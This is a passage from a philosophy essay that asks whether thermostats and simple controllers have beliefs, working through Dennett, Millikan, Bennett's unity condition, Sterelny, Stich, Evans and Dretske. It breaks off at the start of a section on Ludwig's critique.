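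This reply works well for people, but much less well for thermostats. Thermostats of every construction share a pattern that someone who knew only about bending metal would miss, but a simple rule about temperatures and furnaces captures it without mentioning beliefs. *Agents and Devices* (2018) explains that the thermostat is a borderline case because "If temperature is below the command, start heating" is about as simple as "make sure the temperature is close to the command". For a falling stone, Newton's laws are simpler than a story about wanting to reach the ground. For the part of the go-playing program AlphaGo that picks moves without looking ahead, the mechanical description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short.

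Dennett's wording also leaves room for doubt about whether a thermostat believes, because the strategy predicts its behavior reliably but hardly voluminously. There is only one kind of thing to predict. The AlphaGo example suggests, though, that the doubt doesn't come from the thermostat following a fixed rule, since that part of AlphaGo also just reacts to the board.

### What the thermostat's state is about

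Philosophers who ascribe beliefs to thermostats differ on which beliefs they ascribe. McCarthy's thermostat has no opinion about whether the heat is on, but Dennett is willing to suppose that a thermostat can believe that the boiler is on or that it is off. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Jonathan Bennett uses a thermostat that "thinks" closing the switch will make the room warmer to illustrate how belief, desire and behaviour fit together. He also holds, however, that explanations by beliefs and goals must unify behaviour that no single mechanical generalization covers.

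Dennett thinks that even the shortest of these lists credits the thermostat with too much, because it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. He therefore "deinterprets" its beliefs by replacing the words with letters. The thermostat can believe that the A is too F or too G, and that if it wants the A to be more F, it should do K. With a different sensor and output, the same mechanism could control the amount of water in a tank or the speed of a train, so the mechanism alone does not determine what its state is about.

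He then imagines giving the thermostat better connections to the world. It gets an eye that can pick out huddled, shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December. It also gets more tasks, such as buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and checking the weather stripping.

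Each addition makes the mechanism harder to use for anything else. To make the original thermostat control a water tank, we only have to replace the strip with a float and the furnace with a pump. The improved one detects shivering and buys fuel, so we would also have to find a visible sign that a tank is low and something to buy that keeps it full. Eventually, Dennett says, only one interpretation will be practically possible, although others always remain possible in principle.

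The simple thermostat would be in the same state whether it controlled temperature or water, but the improved one, with an eye and an ear, would go into a different state if we moved it. Even people would miss some changes in their surroundings, though. Dennett borrows Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except for some difference that nobody there could detect, such as the chemistry of what people call water. If someone moved you there overnight, you wouldn't know. So what your beliefs are about depends partly on where you are, just as the thermostat's belief is about a particular boiler because that is the one it controls. Dennett concludes that there is "no magic moment" at which a thermostat turns into something that really represents the world, only a very large difference of degree.

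Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, recounts William Ramsey's distinction between what makes a state a representation and what gives it its content. Adding sensors to a thermostat narrows the content of its states. It is less clear that this turns a state that wasn't a belief into one, unless a belief must have fairly definite content. That requirement is plausible, since believing is taking something in particular to be true.

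Searle denied that sensors and motors could make any difference. In his best-known thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English instructions for matching Chinese symbols, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle then supposes that, unknown to the man, some of the symbols come from a robot's camera and others move its arms. The man still understands nothing except the rules. McCarthy answered that the process the man carries out might understand Chinese even if the man doesn't. Dennett can give the same answer, because he asks which interpretations fit the whole robot in its surroundings, and what the man knows doesn't affect that. Searle can still reply that an interpretation may fit the robot well without the robot believing anything.

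### One state that both describes and directs

Even if the thermostat's state is about the room, it might not be a belief, because it seems to be as much an instruction to heat the room as a report that the room is cold. Ruth Millikan (1995) gives an account of such states in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*.

On Millikan's theory, a representation is *directive* if its function is to guide whatever uses it into bringing about what it represents. It is *descriptive* if what it represents has to be so for its users to do their job in the normal way. A belief that there is an umbrella in the closet is descriptive, since it can help someone keep dry only by luck if the umbrella isn't there. A pushmi-pullyu representation is both directive and descriptive. For example, when a hen finds food, her call directs her chicks to come and eat. It also describes where the food is, because coming does them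 no good if there isn't any.

Such a call leads straight to behaviour and isn't just a description added to an instruction. Millikan assumes that a chick doesn't first form the belief that there is food over there, then consult its desire to eat, and then work out what to do. An animal couldn't use a pure description without combining it with a goal, so Millikan thinks that beliefs and desires require at least some practical inference, and probably evolved later. An animal that has them can store information for which it has no immediate use.

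A thermostat's closed switch looks a lot like the hen's call. The switch closes when the room is too cold, and closing starts the heat, with no separate belief and desire in between. This suggests two objections to the argument that thermostats believe. If acting "in ways that would serve its goals" requires goals that are separate from the state in question, the switch doesn't meet the action clause. Otherwise, the switch may meet both clauses, but then meeting them isn't enough for belief.

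The dial complicates this, because turning it up can start the furnace without changing the strip. The curl of the strip and the position of the contact are separate, and together they determine whether the furnace runs. This is closer to McCarthy's alternative description, in which the thermostat has one belief about the actual temperature and another about what it should be. The objection applies more clearly to a kettle that always switches itself off at boiling point.

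The Bayesian controller separates the two more thoroughly. It stores its credence separately from the penalties for its possible mistakes, so a change in the penalties can turn the furnace on or off while the credence stays the same. Since the controller derives its action from both, the credence isn't itself an instruction to heat, and the derivation looks like a simple form of practical inference. If the thermostat's only shortcoming was that it had no belief separate from a desire, the controller may well have beliefs.

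Millikan's discussion of bees makes this less certain. A returning bee's dance seems to cause other bees to mark the location of nectar on an inner map. Millikan says that if a bee only ever uses the mark to fly there and collect nectar, the mark is itself a pushmi-pullyu representation. The controller's credence also has only one use, settling whether to heat. Unlike the bee's mark, it can lead to either of two actions, depending on the costs. But if nobody ever changes the costs, the designer could replace them with a fixed instruction to heat whenever the credence is above 0.25, and the controller would behave exactly the same. It would be odd if this small simplification destroyed a belief.

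Storing the two separately doesn't settle what the numbers mean, either. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a test for whether a physical system counts as an agent. We check whether we can consistently read its states as beliefs that it updates correctly and acts on in the best way for some goal. The controller passes if we say that it starts with a credence of 0.5 and that leaving a cold room unheated is three times as bad as heating a warm one. But it also passes if we say that it starts with a credence of 0.75 and that the two mistakes are equally bad:

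| | Losses of 3 and 1 | Losses of 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting credence | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| After a "cold" reading | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| After a "not cold" reading instead | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Heats when credence is above | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Both columns follow from conditionalization with the same sensor, and they give the same heating decisions after any series of readings because the odds in the second are always three times those in the first. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), an attempt to explain in what sense even a thermostat behaves like an agent, treats this kind of ambiguity as normal. To choose between the columns, we would have to look beyond the controller, for instance at how often the room is cold when the controller starts up.

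Marc Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if simple representations have both descriptive and directive content, the core claims of theories like Millikan's imply that all representations do. Human beliefs would then be pushmi-pullyu representations too, so being one couldn't disqualify a thermostat's state from being a belief. But the contrast between the hen's call and the umbrella belief doesn't seem to depend on any particular theory of content. The call has one effect on the chicks, whereas someone who believes there is an umbrella in the closet may fetch it, lend it to a guest, or conclude that Susan has returned it.

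The controller would be a little more like this if it also used its credence to decide whether to drain the pipes, which is worth doing only when the credence is above 0.9. At 0.82, it would turn on the furnace but not drain the pipes. One more "cold" reading would make it do both.

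## Many sources of evidence and many uses

One proposal is that a state is a belief only if the system can reach it from many sources of evidence and put it to many uses. Once the heating controller also decides when to drain the pipes, its credence that the room is cold has two uses, but still only one source, the sensor. A person could conclude that the room is cold because she is shivering, can see her breath, has read a thermometer or has heard a guest complain. She could then use this conclusion to decide whether to turn on the furnace, drain the pipes, give the dog a blanket or leave the butter out. Perhaps the thermostat lacks this breadth.

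It is hard to say what counts as "many", since fifty identical thermometers wired to one furnace wouldn't obviously make a believer. Jonathan Bennett worked on the problem for about thirty years. Bennett (1986), in *Preface of second edition of Rationality*, recalls that he started in 1963 by asking why an amoeba's moving away from a drop of acid doesn't show that it thinks there is acid behind it. He had no answer at the time.

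### The unity condition

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett illustrates his eventual answer with a thermostat that keeps a room close to 68 degrees. We could say that it wants the room to be at 68 and does what it thinks will achieve this. We could also say that its switch closes whenever its temperature falls to 66 and opens whenever it rises to 70. The second description covers everything the first does, and a single mechanism explains why it is true. Bennett concludes that the first description is useful as an illustration but false, and that we should drop it.

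His general requirement is the unity condition. A system has real thoughts and goals only if some class of its inputs and outputs

1. falls under a single account in terms of thoughts and goals, on which the system acted each time because it thought that this was the way to get a certain kind of thing, G, and
2. does not fall under any one mechanistic generalization.

Bennett offers this as a necessary condition and expects that belief also requires other things.

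When a mechanical description and a description in terms of beliefs both fit, the mechanical one should be preferred, because physical explanations use concepts that apply much more widely and allow more precision. Anyone who explains behaviour by beliefs therefore has to say what this adds. Bennett's answer is that explanations by beliefs group together episodes that physics would treat separately. An animal may run, dig, climb and keep still to get food, and any physical features these episodes share may also be found in episodes unrelated to food. Descartes thought that some human movements had no physical explanation, but hardly anyone now accepts this. Another possible answer is that we often don't know the physical explanation, but then we ought to talk less about beliefs as physiology improves.

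Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, supports this by imagining a physiologist with superhuman knowledge of an animal's brain. If her knowledge is perfect, she can predict every movement the animal will make when a predator appears. If it is only nearly perfect, she can predict that the animal will go to a tree and make roughly climbing movements, but not whether it will hold on tightly enough to escape. Someone who knows only what the animal thinks and wants may have no idea whether it will climb, swim or lie still, but can predict that it will do something likely to save it. So the prediction based on thoughts and wants isn't just a vaguer version of the physiological one. A thermostat doesn't show this difference, because anyone who knows roughly when the switch opens and closes also knows roughly how warm the room will stay.

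The condition allows for degrees. Bennett rejects talk of beliefs when one mechanism covers the whole pattern, welcomes it when the pattern involves thousands of mechanisms, and calls many cases in between "so-so". In one of his examples, a chameleon catches a fly with its tongue, and seems to want the fly and to think that this is the way to get it. Bennett expects that thoughtful people would respond, "Oh, so that's all it was!" if they learned that a fairly simple mechanism links the fly's nearness to the tongue's movement, and the fly's position to the tongue's direction. He takes this as evidence that we already accept something like the unity condition. The evidence is fairly weak, because some people react the same way to a neural explanation of a human choice, which certainly involves more than one mechanism.

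### What counts as one kind of input

For Bennett, a mechanistic generalization links one *sensory* kind of input to one *motor* kind of output. Inputs belong to the same sensory kind if they share an intrinsic nature, such as the chemical composition of a smell. Movements belong to the same motor kind if they use the same muscles in the same way. An *evidential* kind of input, by contrast, consists of inputs that are evidence for the same thing, such as the various signs that a leopard is near. An *instrumental* kind of output consists of movements that are likely to have the same result, such as getting away from the leopard.

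Inputs that differ only in the values of a few parameters count as one kind, so the chameleon's behaviour can be a single pattern even though its tongue goes in different directions. Kinds also depend on how things seem to the animal, not to us. A human observer may find nothing in common among a set of occasions except evidence that some other animal is frightened. But if the animal under study detects the same smell each time, its inputs belong to one sensory kind.

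The distinction suggests a way to test for belief. In *How to read minds in behavior*, Bennett (1991) describes an animal that makes a particular noise whenever it sees a clear sky with a black patch near the middle that covers at least 1% of its visual field. The animal may be warning its group about a predator, or it may just be responding to black patches. Suppose we find that dozens of other kinds of stimulus also produce the call. They might have nothing in common, or a faint smell or a high-pitched sound might have been present every time, in which case one stimulus-response rule covers all the calls. But if the occasions have nothing in common except that each gives the animal evidence of a predator nearby, Bennett thinks we may say that the animal thinks there is a predator nearby.

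The same reasoning helps determine what the animal believes. We need the words "there is a predator nearby" to say what unites the calls, so we are entitled to use them to describe the animal's thought. The reasoning also allows us to attribute mistaken beliefs. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, considers an animal that snaps up flies and occasionally swallows a bit of bark blown past by the wind. It may wrongly think that the bark is a fly, or correctly think that it is getting something small and dark. If this is all the animal ever does with flies and bark, we may not be able to tell which. But if it also catches flies in several other ways and passes up every other chance to eat bark, it probably aims to eat flies and was wrong about the bark.

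Researchers can also vary what the animal has to do. Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, supposes that an animal makes a certain movement whenever it notices a certain smell. The smell usually comes from leopards, and the movement usually gets the animal away from them. To find out whether the animal has any thoughts about leopards, researchers would have to give it other signs of leopards and put it in places where only a different movement would help. If it still avoids the leopards, possibly after a few trials to learn, the rule about the smell doesn't explain its behaviour. Bennett adds that if an animal does follow the simple rule, it makes no difference whether it learned the rule or was born with it.

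Actual experiments can easily stop short of this. Bennett (1988), in *Thoughtful Brutes*, describes work by Peter Marler's team on young cockerels. A cockerel that saw an apparent predator was most likely to give an alarm call if there was a female of its own species in the next cage. It was less likely to call if its neighbour was a male, and almost certain not to if the cage was empty or held another kind of bird. So the call wasn't a reflex response to predators alone. But Marler told Bennett that the cockerel could see its neighbour at the time, so the call might be a fixed response to the two sights together. Bennett wanted to know what a cockerel would do with only indirect evidence about its neighbour, and whether experience could change what it treated as evidence. He guessed that the call would turn out to be a slightly more complicated reflex.

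### Objections to the condition

Donald Davidson thought Bennett had implied that an animal could lose its claim to have beliefs when scientists discovered a single mechanism behind its behaviour. Bennett replied that this was a misunderstanding, because the claim depends on whether there is a single mechanism, not on whether anyone knows about it. On his view, if the chameleon has only one mechanism, it never had thoughts about flies, even before the discovery.

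Christopher Peacocke objected that, according to the condition, a creature with only one way of catching flies can't really be trying to catch them. In reply, Bennett distinguishes two such creatures. One always responds to the same kind of stimulus with the same kind of movement, and he is happy to deny that it has thoughts about flies. The other makes only one kind of movement, but in response to a wide variety of clues. Bennett says that this creature meets the condition, because variety in the inputs is enough. A warning call may be the same every time and still express the thought that a predator is near. Peacocke's criticism led Bennett to this view, a slight change from his position in *Linguistic Behaviour* (1976).

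Bennett thinks the reverse arrangement would be "magic". Suppose the same smell sometimes led an animal to run, sometimes to climb and sometimes to dig, and the animal usually got food as a result. If nothing else in its input varied, it could not tell when to dig and when to climb. This seems right for an animal with one goal, but goals can also vary. A woman who sees an umbrella in the closet may take it because she wants to stay dry, or give it away because she wants to please a guest. Because the unity condition applies to one goal at a time, it mainly tests how many routes lead to a state, and much less how many purposes the state can serve.

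Bennett comes closer to the second kind of breadth when he asks how a monkey could show that it wants its companions to *believe* something. Suppose its call makes them run, freeze or climb, depending on where they are, and each response suits the presence of a predator. The caller may want them to believe that a predator is nearby. But all these responses keep them from being eaten, and perhaps the caller wants only that. Bennett therefore invents an object called a Quark, which the animals can eat, shelter under or use to crack coconuts. If a call leads the others to do whichever of these is appropriate, their responses have no single result in common, and it becomes reasonable to say that the caller wants them to think a Quark is nearby. Bennett suspects that no nonhuman species would meet this standard, though he finds some observations of chimpanzees suggestive.

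Bennett doesn't discuss at length a difficulty about what happens between input and output. Suppose dozens of different clues excite the same neuron in an animal's brain, which then sets off the warning call. The generalization "Whenever this neuron fires, the animal calls" covers every episode. If this counted as a mechanistic generalization, Bennett's condition would exclude exactly the arrangement that the breadth proposal describes, in which many routes lead to a single state. Bennett can avoid this because he defines mechanistic generalizations by sensory inputs and motor outputs, and the neuron's firing is neither. But then the condition doesn't require the many routes to lead to any single inner state.

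Bennett saw this consequence and was unsure what to make of it. At the end of *How to read minds in behavior*, he imagines discovering that an animal's brain contains thousands of mechanisms, each linking one input to one output, and nothing that produces the pattern as a whole. He asks whether we would still say that the animal believes there is a predator nearby, and is sometimes strongly inclined to answer "Why not?" A dispositionalist could agree. A representationalist would have to say that the animal only behaves as if it had the belief, since nothing in its brain stands for the predator.

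The mechanisms can't have come together by coincidence, however. *Linguistic Behaviour* described a lake whose behaviour tended to preserve the local wildlife. Bennett said there that only the simplicity of the mechanism kept the lake from having goals, and readers protested. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations* he agrees with them and gives the example of Joe, who hates about forty cities. These happen to be all and only the cities he knows whose governments have a ward system, but he hates each one for a separate reason. Knowing that he hates Chicago and Detroit therefore gives us no reason to predict that he will hate the next ward-system city he visits. Similarly, an accidental collection of food-getting mechanisms would give us no reason to predict that the animal will get food in some new way. Bennett concludes that something must make the collection more than a coincidence, such as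 evolution, a designer or the animal's own ability to learn.

### The vending machine

Bennett had a different complaint about another simple device, a Coke machine that Ned Block had used to illustrate functionalism. The machine sells Coke for ten cents and accepts nickels and dimes. In its first state, a dime gets a Coke, while a nickel only switches the machine to its second state. In the second state, one more nickel is enough to get a Coke. Block compared the second state to a desire for a nickel.

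The thermostat is too simple to have desires, but it does at least do something that brings about what it supposedly desires, because closing the switch warms the room. A vending machine in its second state does nothing to get a nickel, so we can't say, even loosely, that it does something because it thinks this will bring in a coin. Bennett also considers whether the machine's goal could be to get rid of its drinks. But then any coin it accepts would help it reach that goal, so accepting a coin could never be a mistake. For these reasons he thinks the machine isn't even a primitive model of belief and desire.

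This isn't a serious problem for Block, who only needed a simple example of a state we can define by its inputs, outputs and links to another state. It is more of a problem for anyone who hopes that such a definition will automatically pick out something mental. Bennett does think the machine has one feature that all actual thinkers share. The first nickel has no immediate effect on the machine's output but changes how it responds to the next one. Much of what people learn likewise makes no difference to what they do until they learn something else.

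### Registration and belief

Even a system that meets the unity condition may not believe anything in Bennett's view, because he treats belief as one species of a wider genus. He introduces the genus through a problem about goals. We might try to say that an animal has food as its goal if it does whatever would bring it food. But no animal does this. Bennett imagines a feeder who gives an animal food only after it has lain down and got up again three times running. The animal won't do this unless it somehow has the information that it will work. So the generalization has to be about the animal's information:

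If x registers that doing A would bring it G, then x does A, provided that A is within its powers.

Bennett coined the term "registration" for this very general way of having information. An animal can register that climbing a tree will get it food even if it is too simple to believe anything.

*Linguistic Behaviour* distinguishes belief from other registration partly by *educability*, the ability to change one's responses in the light of experience. Ackerman (1978) points out in a critical notice of the book, *Jonathan Bennett Linguistic Behaviour*, that Bennett included educability because it helps to base the notion of belief on behaviour. Bennett later described an animal that lacks educability. It picks up all kinds of information about how to get food and acts on it in many suitable ways, but it doesn't drop a method that starts to produce something unpleasant, and it never adopts a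 new method that it finds by chance. Such an animal would have registrations and goals, but on the book's 1976 view we shouldn't describe it in terms of beliefs and desires.

Bennett was willing to bet that no animal behaves in such complex ways without some ability to learn, because he thought one was very unlikely to evolve. But Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, imagines an extremely complex device that can hold up a pilot's end of a simple radio conversation but can't learn anything. He says the device wouldn't be conscious, because "consciousness or mentality" depends mainly on flexibility, not on the size of a store of responses. Complexity and flexibility go together in animals, so people can easily overlook the difference.

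Bennett became less confident about the details. In *Cognitive ethology*, he says that belief differs from other registration only in degree, and adds about his attempt to describe the difference, "I probably didn't get it right". *Thoughtful Brutes* describes his whole account of the move from behaviour to belief as "incomplete, and partly wrong". Neither admission troubled him much, because he thought it far more important to understand registration in general than to say what distinguishes belief from the rest of it. To compare belief with routine updating, though, we mainly need that distinction, because a device may register a great deal, and change what it registers whenever its input changes, without having any beliefs.

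### Detecting, tracking and decoupling

In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), Kim Sterelny separates breadth of input from breadth of use more clearly than Bennett does. He distinguishes three ways an organism's inner states can relate to its surroundings.

In the simplest case, detection, one cue sets off one response. A cockroach, for example, runs when it feels a puff of air like the one a lunging toad makes. Detection is quick and needs few resources, but it goes wrong whenever something else produces the cue, and other organisms can exploit it. Some beetles live unharmed in ants' nests because they smell like the colony.

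Robust tracking uses several cues for the same feature of the world, so the organism can still track the feature when one cue is missing or misleading. Sterelny thinks this becomes especially valuable when predators, prey and rivals benefit from hiding or faking the cues. Bennett's predator-calling animal tracks predators robustly, but as far as Bennett describes it, its only response to them is to call.

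The third way is decoupled representation, in which a state tracks some feature of the world without having the function of producing any particular behaviour. The organism can use the information for many purposes, including ones that haven't come up yet. Sterelny regards these states as the belief-like ones. On his account, the predator-calling animal's state isn't yet much like a belief, no matter how many clues can produce it.

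This helps with Millikan's bees, which store the location of nectar and use it only to fly there. If a bee could also use the location to avoid a rival colony, or to find its way home from somewhere new, its state would be more decoupled. Decoupling is also a matter of degree, because a state may have two uses, ten, or an open-ended range. The heating controller's credence now has two uses instead of one. Dennett's improved thermostat also buys fuel and checks the weather stripping, so its state would have more.

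### Updating that stays inside the visual system

Human vision involves a lot of sophisticated updating that nobody would ordinarily call a change of belief. *Early vision* is the part of visual processing that works out things like edges, motion and depth before a person recognises what she is looking at. It estimates depth partly from the small difference between the images in the two eyes. In the 1960s, Bela Julesz made pairs of random-dot pictures that were identical except that a square region in one was shifted slightly sideways. No square is visible in either picture alone, but when each eye sees one of them, most people see a square floating in front of the background or behind it. To produce this effect, the visual system has to match the dots in the two pictures and measure the shift.

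It also combines different kinds of evidence. The slant of a surface affects both the difference between the two eyes' images and the way the surface's texture appears to shrink with distance. Suppose that each cue gives an estimate of the slant, with independent, normally distributed errors. If the estimates are a and b, with variances A and B, and no slant is more likely than any other beforehand, then conditionalization gives a best estimate of

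(a/A + b/B) / (1/A + 1/B)

If the two eyes' images suggest a slant of 40 degrees with a variance of 4, and the texture suggests 30 degrees with a variance of 16, the combined estimate is 38 degrees, because the more reliable cue has four times as much influence. In 2003, David Knill and Jeffrey Saunders found that when people judge slant, they weight the two cues roughly as they would be weighted in this calculation.

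So the visual system responds to evidence at least as well as the heating controller does. But someone looking at Julesz's dots usually has no opinion about how far the square has shifted, and may not know that her visual system has measured it. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), Stephen Stich calls states of this kind "subdoxastic". They carry information and help produce beliefs, but are not beliefs themselves.

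Stich gives two reasons for separating subdoxastic states from beliefs. People generally have conscious access to their beliefs, in that they can report them when asked, but they can't report their subdoxastic states. And a belief can combine with almost any other belief to produce a new one, while subdoxastic states are largely cut off from inference. Stich's example is a rule of grammar, r, of the kind linguists think speakers store unconsciously. Suppose a linguist has r stored in this way and also believes that if r is correct, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If she believed r as well, she would tend to conclude that he is. But merely having r stored in her language system doesn't lead her to this conclusion. The rule affects only a narrow range of her beliefs, such as beliefs about which sentences sound wrong.

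The shift between the dots is similar. Someone may believe that the printer made an error if the square has moved more than two millimetres. Even if her visual system has measured a shift of three millimetres, she won't conclude that the printer made an error until she measures the shift with a ruler.

The estimate of slant is a more revealing case, because the visual system derives it from several cues and it helps guide the hand, the foot and the person's judgments. But if she knows she is looking at an illusion, the surface may still look slanted even though she stops drawing conclusions from the slant. The estimate normally seems to reach her general reasoning only because she believes what she sees. So even a state with many sources and several uses may not be a belief. The ability to combine with whatever else the person believes appears to add something beyond having many sources and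 uses.

Having that ability can't require people to actually combine all their beliefs. David Lewis reported that he once thought Nassau Street ran roughly east-west, that the railroad nearby ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He had apparently used these beliefs on different occasions and never put them together. They could still be beliefs because nothing in the structure of his mind prevented him from combining them, and he could correct the conflict once he noticed it. The linguist, however, can't bring her stored rule into her reasoning just by noticing that it's relevant. As with delusions, it is hard to tell whether someone lacks a capacity or just isn't using it.

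### Recombining concepts

In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), Gareth Evans connects breadth of use with the structure of thought. He compares a rat that avoids a food because it once made the rat ill with a man who believes that the food is poisonous. The rat's state only keeps the rat away from the food. The man may avoid the food too, but he could also keep it from his children, feed it to an enemy, or eat a little to get out of an engagement, depending on what else he believes and wants. Ramsey's chicken is like the rat, since it only avoids the caterpillars. Evans uses the comparison to argue that unconscious knowledge of grammar isn't belief, because it serves only for speaking and understanding a language.

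Evans's best-known requirement is the generality constraint, from *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). If someone can think that a is F, she must also be able to think that a is G, for every property G she has a conception of, and that b is F, for every other thing b she can think about. For example, someone who can think that the room is cold and that the boiler is old must also be able to think that the room is old and that the boiler is cold. Evans allowed exceptions for combinations that make no sense. He argued for the constraint on the grounds that a thought exercises several separate abilities, such as the ability to think about the room and the ability to think of something as cold, and that a person can use each of them in other thoughts.

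The constraint excludes much of early vision. The visual system can assign a shift to different patches of dots, but it can't use its measure of shift to represent a printer as careless or a boiler as cold. The constraint may also exclude many animals. Bennett's caller can apparently think that there is a predator nearby, but nothing in its behaviour suggests that it could think that a predator is asleep or that a tree is nearby. Someone confident that such animals have beliefs might therefore treat the constraint as a condition on conceptual thought and not on belief in general.

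A very limited system can also meet the constraint easily. If a thermostat could think about only one thing and attribute only one property to it, it would meet the constraint because there would be no other combinations to form. A database that can record whether each of three objects is cold or old can represent all six combinations of object and property. Evans would presumably deny that either system has concepts, since having a concept involves much more than storing a label. But that reply would exclude the thermostat mainly through the account of concepts rather than the rule about recombining them.

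### A thermostat with fifty sensors

Giving a thermostat fifty identical thermometers doesn't make much difference to how it does on any of these tests. If it averages their readings and turns on the furnace when the average falls to 66 degrees, its inputs still belong to one sensory kind. The extra thermometers protect it against a broken sensor, but not against anything that skews all the readings.

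A more interesting device would have fifty different kinds of sensor. One measures the air temperature, another detects frost on the window, a third detects chattering teeth, and so on. The device weights and adds the signals, and turns on the furnace when the total is high enough. These inputs seem to have nothing in common except that they are all evidence of cold. Given his reply to Peacocke, Bennett can't object that the device has only one output.

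Someone could object that adding up fifty weighted signals is itself one mechanical rule. Bennett treats inputs as one kind when they differ only in a small number of parameters, and he never says how small. Fifty weights for fifty kinds of signal seems like a lot, so the device probably belongs in his "so-so" range. The other conditions give different results:

| Condition | Where the line falls | The fifty-sensor thermostat |
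|---|---|---|
| Unity condition | Between patterns that one mechanism covers and patterns that need many | Passes to some degree |
| Educability | Between fixed responses and ones that experience can change | Fails, unless it can adjust its weights |
| Robust tracking | Between one cue and several | Passes |
| Decoupling | Between states with one job and states available for many | Fails |
| Inferential integration | Between isolated states and those that combine freely with others | Fails |
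| Generality constraint | Between fixed contents and ones that the system can recombine | Fails, or passes trivially |

Most of these lines are blurred, but they can still help to say what belief is. Bennett, replying to a similar worry about humans and other animals, points out that the difference between tall and short men is one of degree, but there are tall men. A blurred condition can still give a definite answer about an ordinary wall thermostat, which has one sensor, one output and nothing to combine.

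A larger program could pass nearly all the tests. It might store 600 simple claims, each assigning one of thirty properties to one of twenty objects. It might revise these claims when it gets evidence from its many sensors, combine them to draw conclusions, and use the results to run the furnace, order fuel and answer questions about the house. It could also adjust its own weights when its predictions failed. All of this could follow fixed rules. Breadth and integration therefore distinguish broad, connected updating from narrow, isolated updating, but they don't distinguish belief from routine updating. Anyone who accepts them as the missing conditions should also accept that the program has beliefs.

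A functionalist can accept almost all of them, because they concern what causes a state, what it leads to and how it combines with other states. Bennett himself, in *Why is Belief Involuntary?*, says the essential role of belief and desire is to explain how a creature's behaviour relates to its sensory input. Stich's requirement of conscious access is less clearly functional. If it means only that a person can report the state, it describes one more effect. If it means that there is something it is like to have the belief, a description of causes and effects may leave it out. Evans's constraint concerns how a system produces its thoughts as well as which ones it can produce. A look-up table with a separate entry for each of the 600 contents could give the same answers as the larger program without using any ability for more than one of them. A functional definition can include this difference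 in inner organisation.

These conditions change what a functional definition of belief has to describe. The dual-role definition seems to apply to one state at a time, since we can consider the thermostat's strip by itself and ask whether it guides action and responds to evidence. But whether a state combines freely with others depends on what else the system contains. No improvement to the strip itself would give it other states to combine with.

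## Learning, design and training as sources of a state's role

Variety, integration and recombination all concern what a state can do now. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske argued that a state's past matters as well. On his view, an inner state is a belief only if it came to control behaviour through learning, because of what it indicates. If he is right, two devices with different histories could now be alike in every detail and yet only one of them have beliefs.

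### How a state gets recruited

Like Stalnaker, Dretske starts from indication. Smoke indicates fire if there would be no smoke without fire. This relation can depend on local circumstances. In Dretske's example, which Stich (1990) repeats in *Building Belief*, a doorbell indicates that someone is at the door as long as no animals in the neighbourhood press doorbells. If squirrels do press them, the bell doesn't indicate a visitor at all, so it can't indicate one falsely. Beliefs can be false, so indication alone can't make a belief. Dretske therefore adds that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. Such a state can be false because things often fail to perform their functions.

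He distinguishes two kinds of cause to explain how a state could get such a function without a designer. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate them with a visit to a friend's house on a warm day, when the garage door opens by itself. The *triggering* cause is the rising temperature, which bent a metal strip and closed a circuit. The *structuring* cause explains why the thermostat operates the garage door and not the furnace. Perhaps opening the door cools the house or lets the dog out, or perhaps somebody set it up as a joke.

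Dretske's main example of recruitment is a rat in a box with a light and a bar:

1. Before training, the light puts the rat into some perceptual state, C, which indicates that the light is on. C has no effect on whether the rat presses the bar.
2. Sooner or later, the rat happens to press the bar while the light is on, and gets food. Pressing it in the dark brings nothing.
3. After enough repetitions, C causes the rat to press the bar.
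4. C gained this control because it indicates the light. A state that came and went regardless of the light would have been a poor guide to when pressing pays.

C now has the function of indicating the light, and Dretske counts it as a belief, or at least a "proto-belief", that the light is on. If something else puts the rat into C in the dark, the belief is false. He similarly treats the rat's desire for food as its tendency to form such links when they lead to food.

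A thermostat's strip also has the function of indicating temperature. An engineer connected it to the furnace because it bends with the temperature, so its wiring has a structuring cause that involves indication. But the bending affected the wiring only through what the engineer believed. She would have wired in a defective strip just the same if she hadn't noticed that it didn't bend. The rat would not have come to rely on a state that failed to indicate the light, whatever the experimenter believed. So the thermostat represents the temperature, but its strip didn't get its role from the thermostat's own learning, and by Dretske's standard it isn't a belief. The same is true of the Bayesian controller's credence, however well the controller updates it.

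Dretske sometimes plays down the difference between people and thermostats. In *Explaining Behavior*, he compares a thermostat that turns on the furnace because the room has cooled to a duke who stands up because the queen has entered. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* objects that the English word "because" hides a difference between the two cases. In Dutch, *doordat* suits the thermostat but makes the duke sound like an automaton, while *aangezien* suits the duke but suggests that the thermostat thought the matter over. This shows that speakers distinguish two sorts of explanation, but not that the duke's reasons aren't causes. Dutch also has a third word, *omdat*, that fits both sentences.

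Requiring learning excludes the thermostat but not some very simple animals. Lockery and Stich compare Dretske's account with work on *Aplysia*, a sea slug that withdraws its gill when something touches its siphon. Experimenters shocked the slug's tail whenever one sensory neuron from the siphon was active. Afterwards, that neuron produced a stronger gill withdrawal, while a neuron whose activity they hadn't paired with the shock did not. The connections already existed, and learning strengthened one of them. Lockery and Stich argue that this is compatible with Dretske's account, since what matters is why this connection grew stronger and not another. It also means that a sea slug has proto-beliefs about touches to its siphon. Strengthening a connection whenever two events coincide seems about as routine as a thermostat closing a circuit when its strip bends, so a history of learning doesn't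 by itself distinguish believing from routine updating.

### What the past can explain

Dretske wanted his theory to show how the content of a belief helps to explain behaviour. In *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, Ludwig (1993) gives two reasons for thinking that it can't.

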